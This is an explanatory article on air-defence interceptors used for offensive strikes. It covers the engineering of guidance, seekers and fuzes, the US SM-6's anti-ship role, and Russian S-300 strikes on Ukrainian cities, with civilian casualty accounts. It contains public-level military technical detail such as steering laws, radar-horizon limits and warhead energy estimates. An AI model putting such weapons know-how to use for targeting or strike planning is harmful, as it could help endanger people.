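# Defensive Interceptors Repurposed for Offensive Strikes in Recent Wars

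## What an interceptor is and what "defensive" can mean

An interceptor is a missile built to destroy aircraft or other missiles in flight. It is part of an air-defence system, which also includes radars, a command post and launchers. Governments usually call these systems defensive, and that is accurate for most of their uses. In recent years, however, several armed forces have used interceptors in other ways. The US Navy adapted its SM-6 to attack ships. Russia has fired S-300 missiles, which Soviet engineers designed to shoot down aircraft, at Ukrainian cities. Several armies have used long-range air defences to shoot down aircraft far beyond their own lines. Repurposing means using a weapon or service for a task other than its original one, with or without modification. How far an interceptor can be repurposed depends on how the missile works. Whether the new use still counts as defensive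 depends on which of at least four meanings of the word is intended.

### From detection to detonation

The US Army's Patriot, in service since 1982, carries out every step from detection to firing. Its radar has a range of over 100 kilometres and can detect, track and prioritise more than 100 potential targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The radar detects an object when the object reflects its beam, and the system combines many such reflections into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and movement. Computers then classify each track, send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and recommend targets to a crew of about three in the engagement control station. A human operator makes the final decision to fire. Patriot can also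 run the whole process automatically, but the US Army no longer uses that mode because of past friendly-fire incidents.

Once the crew approves a target, the system works out where missile and target can meet, and a launcher fires. The launcher, a trailer that carries the missiles in canisters, can stand up to 10 kilometres from the radar, according to *Patriot*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A rocket motor then brings the missile up to speed. In tactical missiles this boost lasts one to 15 seconds, according to *Proximity Fuze; Propulsion System; Warhead* (Ghose, 2012), a lecture from an engineering course on missile guidance. Some missiles have a second, weaker stage of thrust that holds their speed for most of the remaining flight.

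The missile now has to get close to a target that may be turning. In command guidance, a ground station tracks both missile and target and steers the missile by radio. In inertial guidance, the missile steers by its own measurements of its motion. *Guidance and Control*, a chapter of a naval weapons textbook on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains that accelerometers measure acceleration along three axes. A computer sums the acceleration over time to get speed, then sums the speed to get distance travelled, and compares the result with the planned path.

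Errors accumulate in both sums. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the position estimate is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, grows to 18 metres after one minute and 72 metres after two. Radio updates from the ground can correct the drift. Inertial guidance cannot follow a target that moves unpredictably. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, an overview of missile guidance from a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, treats it as the natural method for long-range ballistic missiles, whose target may be a known set of coordinates. A ballistic missile is powered early in its flight and then mostly follows the arc of a thrown object.

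Most interceptors home in on the target during the last seconds of flight, using a sensor in the missile called a seeker. Some seekers detect the heat of an engine, and others detect radar energy reflected by the target. Radar homing is semi-active if the launching side transmits that energy and active if the missile carries its own transmitter. A ground or ship radar can put far more power on the target, but it must keep pointing at it. A missile with its own transmitter doesn't need that radar once its seeker has locked on, but the transmitter has to be small, so its range is short. Patriot's older family of interceptors, the PAC-2, uses a hybrid method. Its seeker picks up the ground radar's reflected beam and sends the target's direction to the control station, which computes steering orders and radios them to the missile.

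Homing also needs a steering rule, and Palumbo names proportional navigation as one of the oldest and most common. Two objects are on a collision course if the line of sight between them keeps a constant direction while the distance shrinks, so the missile turns in proportion to how fast that line rotates. The rule is usually written *a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*, where *a* is the missile's sideways acceleration, *V* the closing speed, *ω* the rate at which the line of sight rotates, and *N* a constant that designers commonly set between 3 and 5.

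Few missiles of this kind hit their target directly, so most carry a proximity fuze, which keeps the warhead safe until after launch and then detonates it near the target. FAS's *Fuzing*, another chapter of the naval textbook, explains that a missile dropped from a sling may undergo a shock of 500 times gravity, compared with perhaps ten times gravity from its motor, but the shock lasts only an instant. To distinguish a launch from an accident, the safety device arms the warhead only after the acceleration has lasted for a set time. In the type of proximity fuze that Ghose describes, two small radars on opposite sides of the missile produce a saucer-shaped beam around its body, and an object that enters the beam triggers the detonator.

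The fuze's timing has to be precise because the warhead throws its fragments out in a narrow band and the parts of an aircraft worth hitting (the cockpit, engine compressor and flight controls) are small. Closing speeds range from about 180 to 1,800 metres per second. The fuze has to fire almost at once when the interceptor meets the aircraft head-on, but it may need to wait when the interceptor approaches from behind.

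The PAC-2 carries a 90-kilogram warhead that destroys targets with blast and fragments. In the 1991 Gulf War, the warhead sometimes failed to destroy incoming Iraqi missiles completely, and CSIS cites this as one reason for the newer PAC-3, a hit-to-kill interceptor. Hit-to-kill interceptors destroy a target by colliding with it and carry little or no explosive. The PAC-3 weighs 312 kilograms, a third as much as a PAC-2, and has 180 tiny motors near its nose for final course corrections.

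### Which parts need a target in the air

Several of these parts would work just as well in a missile aimed at a bridge. The motor and airframe do the same job whatever the target, and the launcher only has to release the missile in roughly the right direction. Inertial guidance suits a fixed point on the ground better than it suits an aircraft. In two US Army tests in 2004, listed by CSIS, PAC-3 interceptors shot down modified Patriot missiles that were serving as short-range ballistic missile targets. An interceptor can evidently be made to fly like the weapon it was meant to stop. But a test target only has to fly the right arc, and landing close to a chosen building is harder.

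The seeker is usually what makes an interceptor hard to use against ground targets. Proportional navigation would steer a missile into a parked truck as readily as into a bomber if the seeker could measure the truck's direction. An aircraft stands out against empty sky, but a building sits among other objects that also reflect radar, and it may lie below the illuminating radar's horizon. Ships are a partial exception, since a metal hull stands out fairly well from open water. The War Zone's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine* judged it highly unlikely that a crew could illuminate a ground target for the S-300 in most circumstances, and presumed that inertial guidance with radio updates would be accurate enough for larger, area targets.

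Proximity fuzes are a more mixed case. Ghose describes a built-in cut-off that suppresses reflections from beyond the warhead's lethal radius, so that the sea or a row of houses beneath a low-flying target does not set off the warhead. A missile that dives at the houses brings them inside that radius, and whether the warhead then detonates depends on the fuze's other filters, which test the frequency and strength of the returning signal. Because a missile that misses might fall live on friendly territory, designers can also add a timer that makes the warhead safe, or detonates it in the air, after the expected moment of interception. A long flight to a ground target could outlast this timer, so someone would have to reset or remove it. Some weapons for use against troops also carry proximity fuzes, according to FAS, because they do more harm when they burst above the ground than on contact.

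FAS's *Warheads*, from an introductory course on naval weapons, explains that aircraft are especially vulnerable to fragments, while only extensive blast brings down a building. Blast requires a heavy charge. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, so doubling that distance takes eight times the explosive. Interceptor designers keep warheads light because every extra kilogram reduces speed, altitude and agility. The SM-6 carries a 64-kilogram warhead, while dedicated anti-ship missiles carry warheads of more than 200 kilograms, according to CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)*. A hit-to-kill interceptor would have little besides its own mass and speed to damage a target on the ground.

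A fragmentation warhead is also dangerous on the ground, because people are vulnerable to fragments for much the same reason as aircraft are. An interceptor that comes down in a street may leave the buildings standing and still kill people outside. The parts designed for the air make it an inefficient weapon against most targets on land. This matters a good deal to an army with better missiles to spare, but it does not prevent anyone from firing interceptors at the ground.

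### Four senses of "defensive"

The Lapwing, an imaginary interceptor, has a range of 150 kilometres, a fragmentation warhead, a semi-active seeker and inertial guidance that accepts radio updates. Its owner has bought several batteries and calls them defensive.

Calling a weapon "defensive" may mean that engineers designed it for defense. The Lapwing clearly fits this definition, since its makers designed the seeker, fuze and warhead only to kill aircraft.

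"Defensive" may instead describe what the weapon can physically do. By that standard the Lapwing is not purely defensive, because its crew can enter the coordinates of a power station 80 kilometres away and land the warhead somewhere near it.

"Defensive" may also describe the mission. In this sense, a crew uses a Lapwing defensively when it fires it at a bomber approaching the capital, but not when it fires an identical one at a power station.

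The last sense of "defensive" concerns the effect on an opponent's security. Lapwing batteries on the border make a neighbour less safe if they can reach its aircraft taking off from its own airfields, even if no crew ever aims an interceptor at a ground target.

The verdicts conflict as soon as the Lapwing leaves the simplest case. Suppose a crew shoots down a radar aircraft 120 kilometres inside the neighbour's territory. The unmodified missile has done what its designers intended, and the neighbour has lost the ability to watch its own sky. Whether the mission was defensive depends on what the aircraft was doing and on how much of the war one counts as the mission. A battery that protects an invading column from air attack defends the column with each shot, but it does so in support of an offensive. Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in October 1973 is the standard historical example.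 Surface-to-air missiles covered the battlefield, and the attack could hardly have succeeded without them. The missiles were defensive by design and every launch was a response to an approaching aircraft, but for Israel they were part of the assault.

Location alone can also change whether an interceptor counts as defensive. If the owner moves the batteries 200 kilometres back from the border, they no longer threaten the neighbour's airfields, even though their design and physical abilities are the same. Fixed installations reassure neighbours because they can't be moved closer, but Patriot and similar systems are mobile.

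Repurposing is mostly a gap between the first sense and the third, between what the designers intended and what a crew does on a given day. Physical capability limits that gap. Outsiders, however, have to judge a launcher before it is used, and they can rarely inspect its software or verify its owner's intentions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a defensive version or use of a technology from an offensive one. When it is low, a neighbour has reason to prepare for the worst use the hardware allows, and the owner's assurances, even if sincere, do little to change that.

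The same question matters for artificial intelligence, because some proposals for living safely with advanced AI rely on services that only protect. A defensive AI service is an AI system offered for a bounded protective task, such as finding and fixing software flaws. The engineer Eric Drexler includes such services in his model of comprehensive AI services, in which advanced AI is a collection of task-focused services rather than one general agent. As with interceptors, a system's abilities can extend beyond its developer's purpose, since a program that finds software flaws to repair them also finds flaws that an attacker could use.

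## The SM-6, an air-defence missile that can sink ships

The SM-6, or Standard Missile-6, is an interceptor that the US Navy has openly given a second role. Raytheon built it largely from parts of other missiles. According to CSIS, its booster and main motor come from the SM-3, an interceptor for ballistic missiles, its airframe from the older SM-2, and its seeker from AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The Navy particularly wanted the active seeker, which can home in on aircraft that the launching ship cannot detect. By July 2011, the missile had succeeded in seven of 12 attempted intercepts in trials. It was first deployed at sea in November 2013, and just over two years later an SM-6 sank a frigate.

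### Standard missiles against a ship in 1988

Earlier Standard missiles could also attack ships, and the US Navy used them that way on 18 April 1988 during Operation Praying Mantis. American forces were striking Iranian vessels and oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after an Iranian mine had badly damaged a US frigate. The Joshan, a 45-metre Iranian missile boat, fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at the cruiser USS Wainwright and narrowly missed. The Wainwright and the frigate USS Simpson fired back with SM-1 Standard missiles.

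In Spindler's account of the battle, one of the Simpson's missiles exploded almost on top of the Joshan and probably wrecked its fire-control radar. After a hit from the cruiser Wainwright, the boat was burning from bridge to stern but not sinking, and the Simpson then hit it again. Ships' guns finally sank it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 018*. The Navy magazine *All Hands* credits only the missiles with destroying the boat and lists a third ship among those that fired them. On the same day, the Wainwright also damaged an Iranian F-4 fighter with a longer-range missile from the same Standard family.

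The SM-1's surface mode had a short range because its semi-active seeker depended on the firing ship's radar beam, which travels in a nearly straight line while the sea curves away beneath it. The distance to the radar horizon in kilometres is roughly *d* = 4.1(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. If both are 15 metres above the water, the horizon is about 32 kilometres away. The SM-2's surface mode had the same limit, even though the missile could fly much farther against an aircraft at high altitude.

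### A secret test and a $2.9 billion plan

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Navy had few enemy fleets to prepare for. It filled the launch tubes of its destroyers and cruisers with Tomahawk missiles for land targets and Standards for air defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Anti-Aircraft Missile Sinks Ship*. The Navy dismantled its anti-ship version of the Tomahawk in 1994. That left the Harpoon, whose range of about 60 nautical miles (110 kilometres) was shorter than that of newer Russian and Chinese missiles. By 2015 the leaders of the surface fleet were promoting "distributed lethality", which the Hudson Institute's *The U.S. Navy's Surface Force Just Got a Lot Deadlier* describes as arming more ships for attack and operating them away from the main fleet, so that an enemy would have many more targets to find and strike.

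When USNI News asked in 2015 whether the Navy was creating an anti-ship version of the SM-6, a senior defence official answered that nobody would ever confirm it. On 18 January 2016, the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-6 at the decommissioned frigate Reuben James off Hawaii and sank it. This was the first time an SM-6 had destroyed a surface target at sea, according to *U.S. Navy Is Turning Anti-Aircraft and Cruise Missiles into Ship Killers* (Dillow, 2016).

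The Reuben James was a real warship of about 4,000 tonnes, but it was an easy target in some respects. It had no crew to manoeuvre, jam the missile's seeker or shoot at the missile. It was also easier to sink because nobody was aboard to fight fires and close hatches, although an empty hulk has no ammunition to explode and little fuel to burn. SM-6s destroyed five air targets at the same test range that month. In March an SM-6 failed to hit either of two low-altitude targets in a development test, according to *SM-6*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The office also listed a classified performance deficiency, known since 2013, that the Navy had not yet fixed.

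Ash Carter, then US defense secretary, announced the SM-6's anti-ship role to sailors in San Diego on 3 February 2016. He said the Navy had secretly tested the missile in that role the month before and that it had worked. He called it a good deal for taxpayers, who were getting "two capabilities in one missile". Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon would request $2.9 billion over five years to maximise production and add the new role. Dillow put the purchase at 625 missiles, or about $4.6 million each. Raytheon had already delivered about 250.

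Carter was right that the Navy avoided the cost of developing a new missile and did not have to find room for one aboard its ships. His argument is weaker on the missiles themselves, because each SM-6 fired at a ship is no longer available for air defence. The same budget plan included $927 million for the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and money for a new anti-ship Tomahawk, so the Pentagon evidently did not expect the SM-6 to fill the gap alone.

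### What had to change

Carter called the anti-ship mode "brand-new". The Navy's announcement, NAVSEA's *Navy successfully tests new SM-6 capability* (2016), called it a "legacy" capability of the SM-2 that the Navy had carried forward into the SM-6 and the latest version of Aegis, the combat system that connects a ship's radars, computers and launchers. The descriptions are compatible because the surface mode was old, but the Navy could now use it against ships beyond the horizon. Rear Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the Navy office responsible for Aegis, connected the test with "a shift to delivering offensive capability".

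The active seeker made the longer range possible. The launching ship steers the SM-6 by radio during the middle of its flight, and the seeker can take over near the target, but an aircraft or another ship must first find the target and report its position to the crew. CSIS lists a range of 370 kilometres and a speed of 1.03 kilometres per second, which implies a flight of at least six minutes at maximum range. A warship travelling at 30 knots covers about 5.5 kilometres in that time, so the missile needs either updates on the way or a seeker that can search several kilometres of sea.

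The Navy already had a network that let the E-2, a radar plane, guide an SM-6 to aircraft beyond the firing ship's horizon. In 2016 Eric Wertheim, a naval analyst, asked whether an E-2 could also direct the missile at distant surface craft. DOT&E described a related concept for hitting surface targets at long range and recorded a successful demonstration off Hawaii in January 2016, very probably the Reuben James shot. But a decommissioned frigate off a test range is much easier to locate than an enemy ship trying to hide.

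Most of the publicly known changes were in software. Raytheon told USNI News that the big difference it could discuss in the next version, Block IA, was the addition of GPS. But the John Paul Jones had fired a Block I, so GPS was apparently not essential for hitting a ship. GPS would be more useful against fixed targets on land, because a seeker built for aircraft has trouble picking out a building. Navy commanders had already suggested using the SM-6 against land targets, and TWZ's *AIM-174 Missile Brings Navy's Future Counter-China Air Combat Strategy Into Focus* distinguishes between the flight profiles for surface strike, land attack and missile defence. The launch tubes, motors and airframe stayed the same, as did the warhead, as far as published specifications show.

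### A light warhead at high speed

The SM-6's warhead weighs less than a third as much as the Harpoon's. In open air, by the cube-root rule, a charge three times as heavy produces a given pressure only about 1.4 times as far away. But inside a ship, bulkheads confine the explosion, and the pressure that builds up in a compartment depends more directly on the amount of explosive, so a heavy warhead that detonates inside the hull can do damage that a light one cannot.

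Speed makes up part of the deficit. An SM-6 that weighed 500 kilograms and was travelling at 1,000 metres per second on impact would have a kinetic energy (½*mv*²) of ½ × 500 × 1,000², or 250 million joules. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, so this is equivalent to about 60 kilograms of TNT. A missile of the same weight travelling at 250 metres per second, a typical subsonic speed, would have one-sixteenth as much energy, equivalent to less than 4 kilograms of TNT.

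The assumed weight is plausible. The U.S. Navy's *AIM-174B Gunslinger (SM-6 Air Launched Configuration)* gives a weight of 830 kilograms for an SM-6 without its booster, and much of that is propellant that burns in flight. The assumed speed may be too high, because the missile slows after its motor burns out and again as it descends into thicker air. At 700 metres per second, the impact energy would be half as much, equivalent to 29 kilograms of TNT. Even at the higher speed, and counting the whole 64-kilogram warhead as TNT, the impact and explosion together would release as much energy as about 124 kilograms of TNT.

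An impact also does different damage from an explosion of equal energy. A blast spreads in every direction, while an impact concentrates its energy along a narrow path. A fast missile may pass through a ship's thin upper structure and come out the other side still carrying much of its energy.

James Holmes, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, argued in War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Navy's Big New Missile Mod* in February 2016 that the warhead was probably too small to sink a major warship. He thought a "mission kill", which temporarily disables a ship, was more realistic, and called the SM-6 a "gap-filler". The Navy had not yet revealed that the frigate Reuben James had sunk after an SM-6 hit. The Joshan, a much smaller vessel with a crew aboard, is better evidence for Holmes's view because several Standards set it on fire without sinking it.

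A mission kill may be enough in a battle. Fragments that tear through an aircraft can also tear through radar antennas, and a ship that has lost its radars can't guide most of its own missiles. The enemy may repair the ship and send it back to sea weeks later, after the battle has ended.

### On land and under a fighter's wing

The US Army has taken the strike role further than the Navy. Its Typhon system fires SM-6s and Tomahawks from trailers. A treaty with Russia banned such launchers until it lapsed in 2019. A battery has four launchers, a command post and support vehicles, but no radar of its own for finding aircraft. Although the SM-6 is primarily an air-defence weapon, the Army intends to use it from Typhon mainly against targets on land and at sea, "essentially as a short-range ballistic missile", according to TWZ's *SM-6 Fired At Target Ship Down Under By U.S. Army's Typhon Launcher*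 (2025).

In July 2025, soldiers of the Army's 3rd Multi-Domain Task Force fired an SM-6 from a Typhon launcher in Australia's Northern Territory and sank a target at sea. It was Typhon's first live firing outside the continental United States. The unit's commander, Colonel Wade Germann, called it a step forward in striking targets at sea from land. The Army had already sent Typhon launchers to the Philippines in April 2024, and a C-17 transport plane can deliver them to fairly rough airfields.

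Moving the SM-6 from ships to trailers also makes its purpose easier for neighbouring countries to judge. Aboard a destroyer, the missile might be there to protect the ship or to attack another one, and an outsider cannot tell which. In a Typhon battery, which has Tomahawks but no air-defence radar, it is fairly easy to recognise as a strike weapon.

The Navy's F/A-18E/F Super Hornet fighters carry another version, the AIM-174B. Observers first saw one on a test aircraft in 2021, and the Navy confirmed in July 2024 that it had deployed the weapon, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Confirms SM-6 Air Launched Configuration is 'Operationally Deployed'* (2024). Engineers removed the heavy booster, because the fighter already provides height and speed, and added a reinforced spine and fin locks so that an aircraft could carry it safely. The AIM-174B has the longest range of any air-to-air missile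 the Navy has fielded. Vice Admiral Dan Cheever, quoted by 19FortyFive, praised it for letting the Super Hornet "out-stick", or outrange, enemy fighters.

The AIM-174B still destroys aircraft, as the SM-6's designers intended, but a fighter can carry it hundreds of kilometres from the fleet to attack them there. Its next task may be purely defensive, as the US Missile Defense Agency has considered using it to stop hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, according to Naval News' *Missile Defense Agency Looks to AIM-174B for Counter-Hypersonic Role*.

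General Atomics, a US defence company, presented a more radical idea at the Euronaval trade show in November 2026. Its display showed a Super Hornet launching a missile containing seven Vektrex munitions, small guided projectiles that glide to their targets. The company did not name the missile, but Lariosa (2026) wrote in *General Atomics Concept Eyes Vektrex in Air-Launched Missile* that it looked like an AIM-174B. A fighter with four such missiles could carry 28 projectiles, each able to strike a separate target. General Atomics designed Vektrex for 155-millimetre howitzers, and the air-launched version is only a concept. If it is built, the interceptor's motor and airframe would carry the glide munitions, which would supply the guidance and explosive needed for ground targets.

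### No confirmed hit on a ship in combat

Raytheon describes the SM-6 as "the only combat-proven weapon" that can perform air defence, ballistic missile defence and attacks on surface targets. The phrase comes from the company's announcement of a new contract, reproduced in Naval News' *Raytheon awarded $24.4 billion multi-year contract for SM-6 interceptors* (2026). The description would be accurate even if the missile had worked in combat in only one of these roles, as long as it was capable of all three.

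The SM-6's first known combat use was defensive. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Carney fired one in the Gulf of Aden at an anti-ship ballistic missile launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. An unnamed US official told Fox News that the ship had used an SM-6, according to TWZ's *Navy's SM-6 Missile Used In Combat*. TWZ also noted that some of the Houthis' anti-ship ballistic missiles are converted SA-2s, Soviet interceptors from the early Cold War. The type of missile the Carney shot down remains unknown, but American ships have had to prepare for attacks by repurposed interceptors.

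The 2026 war with Iran gave the US Navy its best opportunity to use the anti-ship mode. In the first ten days, American forces destroyed 50 Iranian naval vessels with "artillery, fighters, bombers, and sea-launched missiles", in the words of General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His phrase "sea-launched missiles", quoted in TWZ's *U.S. Striking Iranian Navy Ships With Ballistic Missiles* (2026), could refer to several weapons.

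US officials have identified some of the others. Caine said ATACMS, an Army ballistic missile, sank several ships and a submarine (Roaten, 2026, in *Iran conflict 2026*). A US submarine torpedoed an Iranian warship in the Indian Ocean (Fabey, 2026, in *Iran conflict 2026*). Neither account mentions an SM-6.

No one has publicly confirmed that an SM-6 has hit a surface target in combat, though one of the unspecified sea-launched missiles may have been an SM-6 that did so. For now, the evidence for the anti-ship role consists of tests on undefended targets and the 1988 battle, in which the Navy used an older missile.

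### What a shot at a ship costs the defence

Holmes also warned of "zero-sum competition" between attack and defence. An SM-6 fired at an enemy ship is no longer available to stop an incoming missile. US warships launch their large missiles from vertical cells in the hull. A cruiser has about 120 cells and a destroyer fewer than 100, and crews could not reload them at sea when he was writing. A captain's superiors therefore have to guess what kind of battle the ship will fight before it leaves port. Holmes expected air defenders to be reluctant to use their interceptors against ships, and at about $4 million a shot he doubted that crews would get much practice.

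The Navy argues that a flexible magazine wastes fewer missiles. Breaking Defense explained in 2016 that a ship carrying single-purpose missiles may finish a battle with many unused because the enemy it had prepared for never came. If the SM-6 can hit aircraft and ships, and a new Tomahawk can hit ships and land targets, two kinds of missile cover the fleet's three main missions.

A simple example shows when each side is right. Suppose a ship has 40 cells for air defence and attacks on ships, and every target takes one missile. If it carried 20 dedicated missiles of each type and faced 35 incoming missiles and five enemy ships, it would run out of interceptors with 15 attackers still on the way and 15 anti-ship missiles unused. Forty dual-role missiles would be enough for every target. But if there were 35 incoming missiles and 25 shots to take at ships, the ship would have 40 missiles for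 60 targets, and each one it fired at a ship would leave one fewer for defence. Dual-role missiles are therefore valuable when nobody knows which threat will come, but they only let the captain choose which targets to leave alone when both threats come at once and the ship has too few missiles.

However, firing SM-6s at ships can sometimes save interceptors. An enemy ship carrying eight anti-ship missiles could force the defender to make eight interceptions, whereas one or two SM-6s might disable it before it fires. This works only if the crew finds the ship first and the SM-6s arrive before it has launched all its missiles.

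Defensive use alone has strained supplies. US forces have fired SM-6s at Shahed drones, which cost a small fraction as much, according to a report in The Times that Militarnyi summarised. In October 2026 the Navy awarded Raytheon a contract worth up to $24.4 billion for more SM-6s, more than eight times the sum in Carter's plan. It runs for five years, with options for two more. *US Navy awards RTX's Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns* (Stone, 2026) linked the order to a Pentagon effort to refill stockpiles depleted by conflicts in the Middle East. A larger stockpile eases the shortage on shore, but the number of missiles a destroyer can carry is still limited by its launch cells.

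Dedicated anti-ship weapons could relieve more of the pressure. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that during its 2026 deployment the destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles and launched dozens of Tomahawks at Iranian military targets. A photograph of one of these launches may show the new anti-ship Tomahawk, according to Sauer and Fabey (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. A captain with that missile aboard has less reason to fire an SM-6 at a ship. The main exception is a target that must be hit quickly, because a Tomahawk flying at 250 metres per second takes about 25 minutes to cover 370 kilometres, roughly four times as long as an SM-6 at its listed speed.

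## S-300 missiles fired at Ukrainian cities

Russia's use of air-defence missiles against ground targets required much less engineering than the SM-6's anti-ship role. The S-300 is a family of Soviet air-defence systems that entered service in 1979, and the S-400 is its successor. Since July 2022, Russian crews have fired interceptors from both at Ukrainian towns and cities, killing dozens of civilians.

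Two types of missile account for most of these strikes. The older 5V55 weighs about 1.66 tonnes, carries a warhead of roughly 130 kilograms and can reach aircraft up to 75 kilometres away, according to EMPR's *Russia’s S-400 Arsenal* (2026). The 48N6 weighs about 1.8 tonnes, with a warhead of 143 to 180 kilograms, depending on the version. Later S-300 and S-400 launchers can often fire the same 48N6 missiles, so investigators can't always tell from a fragment which system fired the missile.

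### A ground mode older than the war

The S-300's designers designed it to be able to hit stationary ground targets from the start, according to a 2011 article on the Belarusian news site Naviny, which The War Zone summarised. Soviet crews did not practise such strikes because S-300 missiles were expensive and the army had plenty of ballistic missiles. By 2011 those ballistic missiles were scarcer, and newer systems were replacing the older S-300s, which left spare interceptors.

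In May 2011, three Russian regiments fired five S-300 missiles at ground targets on the Telemba training ground in eastern Siberia. The Russian military reported that all five hit. Belarus held its own test later that year against targets representing "important ground targets on the territory of a potential enemy". Naviny reported that the Belarusian missiles had a maximum range of 120 kilometres against ground targets and that their guidance, rather than the motor, set this limit.

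Russian crews returned to Telemba in March 2017 and attacked an enemy's simulated ground air defences, according to TASS's *S-300 missiles strike simulated enemy’s ground air defenses in East Siberian drills*. S-300 units of the same military district also trained without missiles that year, using "electronic launches" against imaginary armoured vehicles, according to Espreso's *How Russia turns its S-300 and S-400 air defense systems* (2023).

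Five hits out of five at Telemba are poor evidence of accuracy in war. The crews knew the exact coordinates, nobody was shooting at them, and they could place the launchers as close to the target as they liked. But the exercises do show that Russian soldiers did not improvise the ground mode in 2022.

### The strikes

The first reports came from Mykolaiv, a southern city then close to the front. In early July 2022 the regional governor, Vitaliy Kim, said Russia had fired 12 S-300 missiles at ground targets in the region. He said they had GPS guidance but were still inaccurate.

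More salvos followed within days. Kim counted six missiles on 9 July and reported no victims, according to Ukrinform's *Russian invaders fire six missiles from S-300 system at Mykolaiv*. On 14 July, nine more damaged two educational institutions and a hotel and injured one person, according to a preliminary count from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia strikes Mykolaiv with 6 S-300 missiles* (2022) reported that six missiles set fire to a storage facility and dry grass on 23 July, and that some landed on the outskirts. On 26 July, Russia fired 12 S-300 missiles and six Kh-59 air-launched guided missiles at the region and hit a railway bridge, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Governor* (2022).

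Those four attacks used 33 S-300 missiles and produced one reported injury. The attack of 12 July shows how much casualties depended on luck. *Russians attack Mykolaiv with S-300s and MLRS from Kherson region* (Mazurenko, 2022) reports that 12 people were hurt and that the city's mayor counted 24 craters from S-300s and rocket artillery. The tail of one missile went through a five-storey building from the fourth floor to the second.

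On 30 September 2022, missiles hit a convoy of civilian cars at a car market on the southern edge of Zaporizhzhia, where people were waiting to cross into Russian-occupied territory to fetch relatives and deliver aid. The United Nations' *Report on the human rights situation in Ukraine* (2023) records 32 people killed and 90 injured, while EMPR puts the injured at 118. A Ukrainian presidential official gave a preliminary count of 16 S-300 missiles, according to Euromaidan Press (2022). EMPR reports that four of them struck the market and the convoy.

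Amnesty International's *All those responsible for Russia’s repeated unlawful attacks in Ukraine* (2022) placed the market about 27.5 kilometres from the front line. A crater near the cars was five metres wide and 2.5 metres deep, which Amnesty considered consistent with the warhead of a large guided missile. The depth also suggests that the warhead exploded at or below ground level, although it was designed to explode in the air near an aircraft.

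On 14 January 2023, missiles reached Kyiv from the north. Markings on the fragments identified them as 48N6DMs, a long-range version of the 48N6. Ukrainian specialists estimated that they had flown more than 200 kilometres, perhaps from Russia's Bryansk region. EMPR treats this as a well-founded Ukrainian assessment rather than an established fact, because nobody published the final results of the examination. It gives no casualty figure.

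The missile can reach about 2.5 kilometres per second, so the flight took only a few minutes, and people in the Kyiv region did not always get a warning during the January attack. When an S-300 or S-400 battery launches a missile, Ukrainian observers also have to work out whether the crew is firing at an aircraft or at the ground. The two kinds of launch look alike at first, and telling them apart uses up time that people need to reach shelter.

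Sloviansk, in the Donetsk region, came under attack at about 4 p.m. on 14 April 2023. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2024) records ten people killed, including a boy, and 13 injured. All ten died in a residential building that lost its top two floors. Ukrainian authorities told the commission that Russia had fired seven projectiles. EMPR reports eight missiles and, as of the end of the rescue operation, 15 dead and 24 injured.

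On the evening of 21 October 2023, two missiles struck a depot of the postal company Nova Poshta in Novyi Korotych, near Kharkiv. Eight people died and 15 were injured. Ukrainian prosecutors preliminarily identified the weapons as S-300 missiles fired from Russia's Belgorod region, just across the border, and explosives experts recovered characteristic fragments at the site.

The strikes continued into the war's third year. A night attack on Mykolaiv on 15 October 2024, which the governor attributed to S-300 missiles, killed one woman and injured 16 other people, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *One killed and 16 injured in Russian missile attack on Ukrainian city* (2024).

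### Why accuracy falls with distance

An S-300 crew attacking a building can't use the missile's radar homing and has to rely on command guidance. According to Defense Mirror, the crew enters the target's coordinates and the height at which the warhead should explode, and the ground radar also controls the detonation. Steering the missile precisely therefore requires a radar that can detect it and measure its position accurately.

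The radar horizon limits strikes on land, as it limited the range of the SM-1's surface mode. Solving the horizon formula, *d* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), for the missile's height gives *h*₂ = (*d*/4.12 − √*h*₁)². For an antenna 5 metres above the ground and a target 100 kilometres away, this is (24.3 − 2.2)², or about 485 metres. Below that height, the missile is behind the horizon and the crew can no longer correct its course.

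The radar also makes errors in measuring direction. An error of one milliradian, or about 0.06 degrees, puts the missile one metre to the side for every kilometre of distance. Range errors do not grow in the same way, because the radar measures range by timing an echo.

| Distance from radar to target | Height at which the radar loses the missile | Sideways error from one milliradian | Time left before impact |
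|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 56 m | 40 m | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 km | 485 m | 100 m | 0.7 seconds |
| 200 km | 2,100 m | 200 m | 3 seconds |

The last column assumes the missile comes down at 45 degrees and 1,000 metres per second. On those assumptions, losing the beam at the horizon adds little error by itself, since the missile can't drift far in three seconds. Hills, trees and buildings can block the beam well above the theoretical horizon, and a shallower descent leaves more time without contact, but the angular error probably still matters more.

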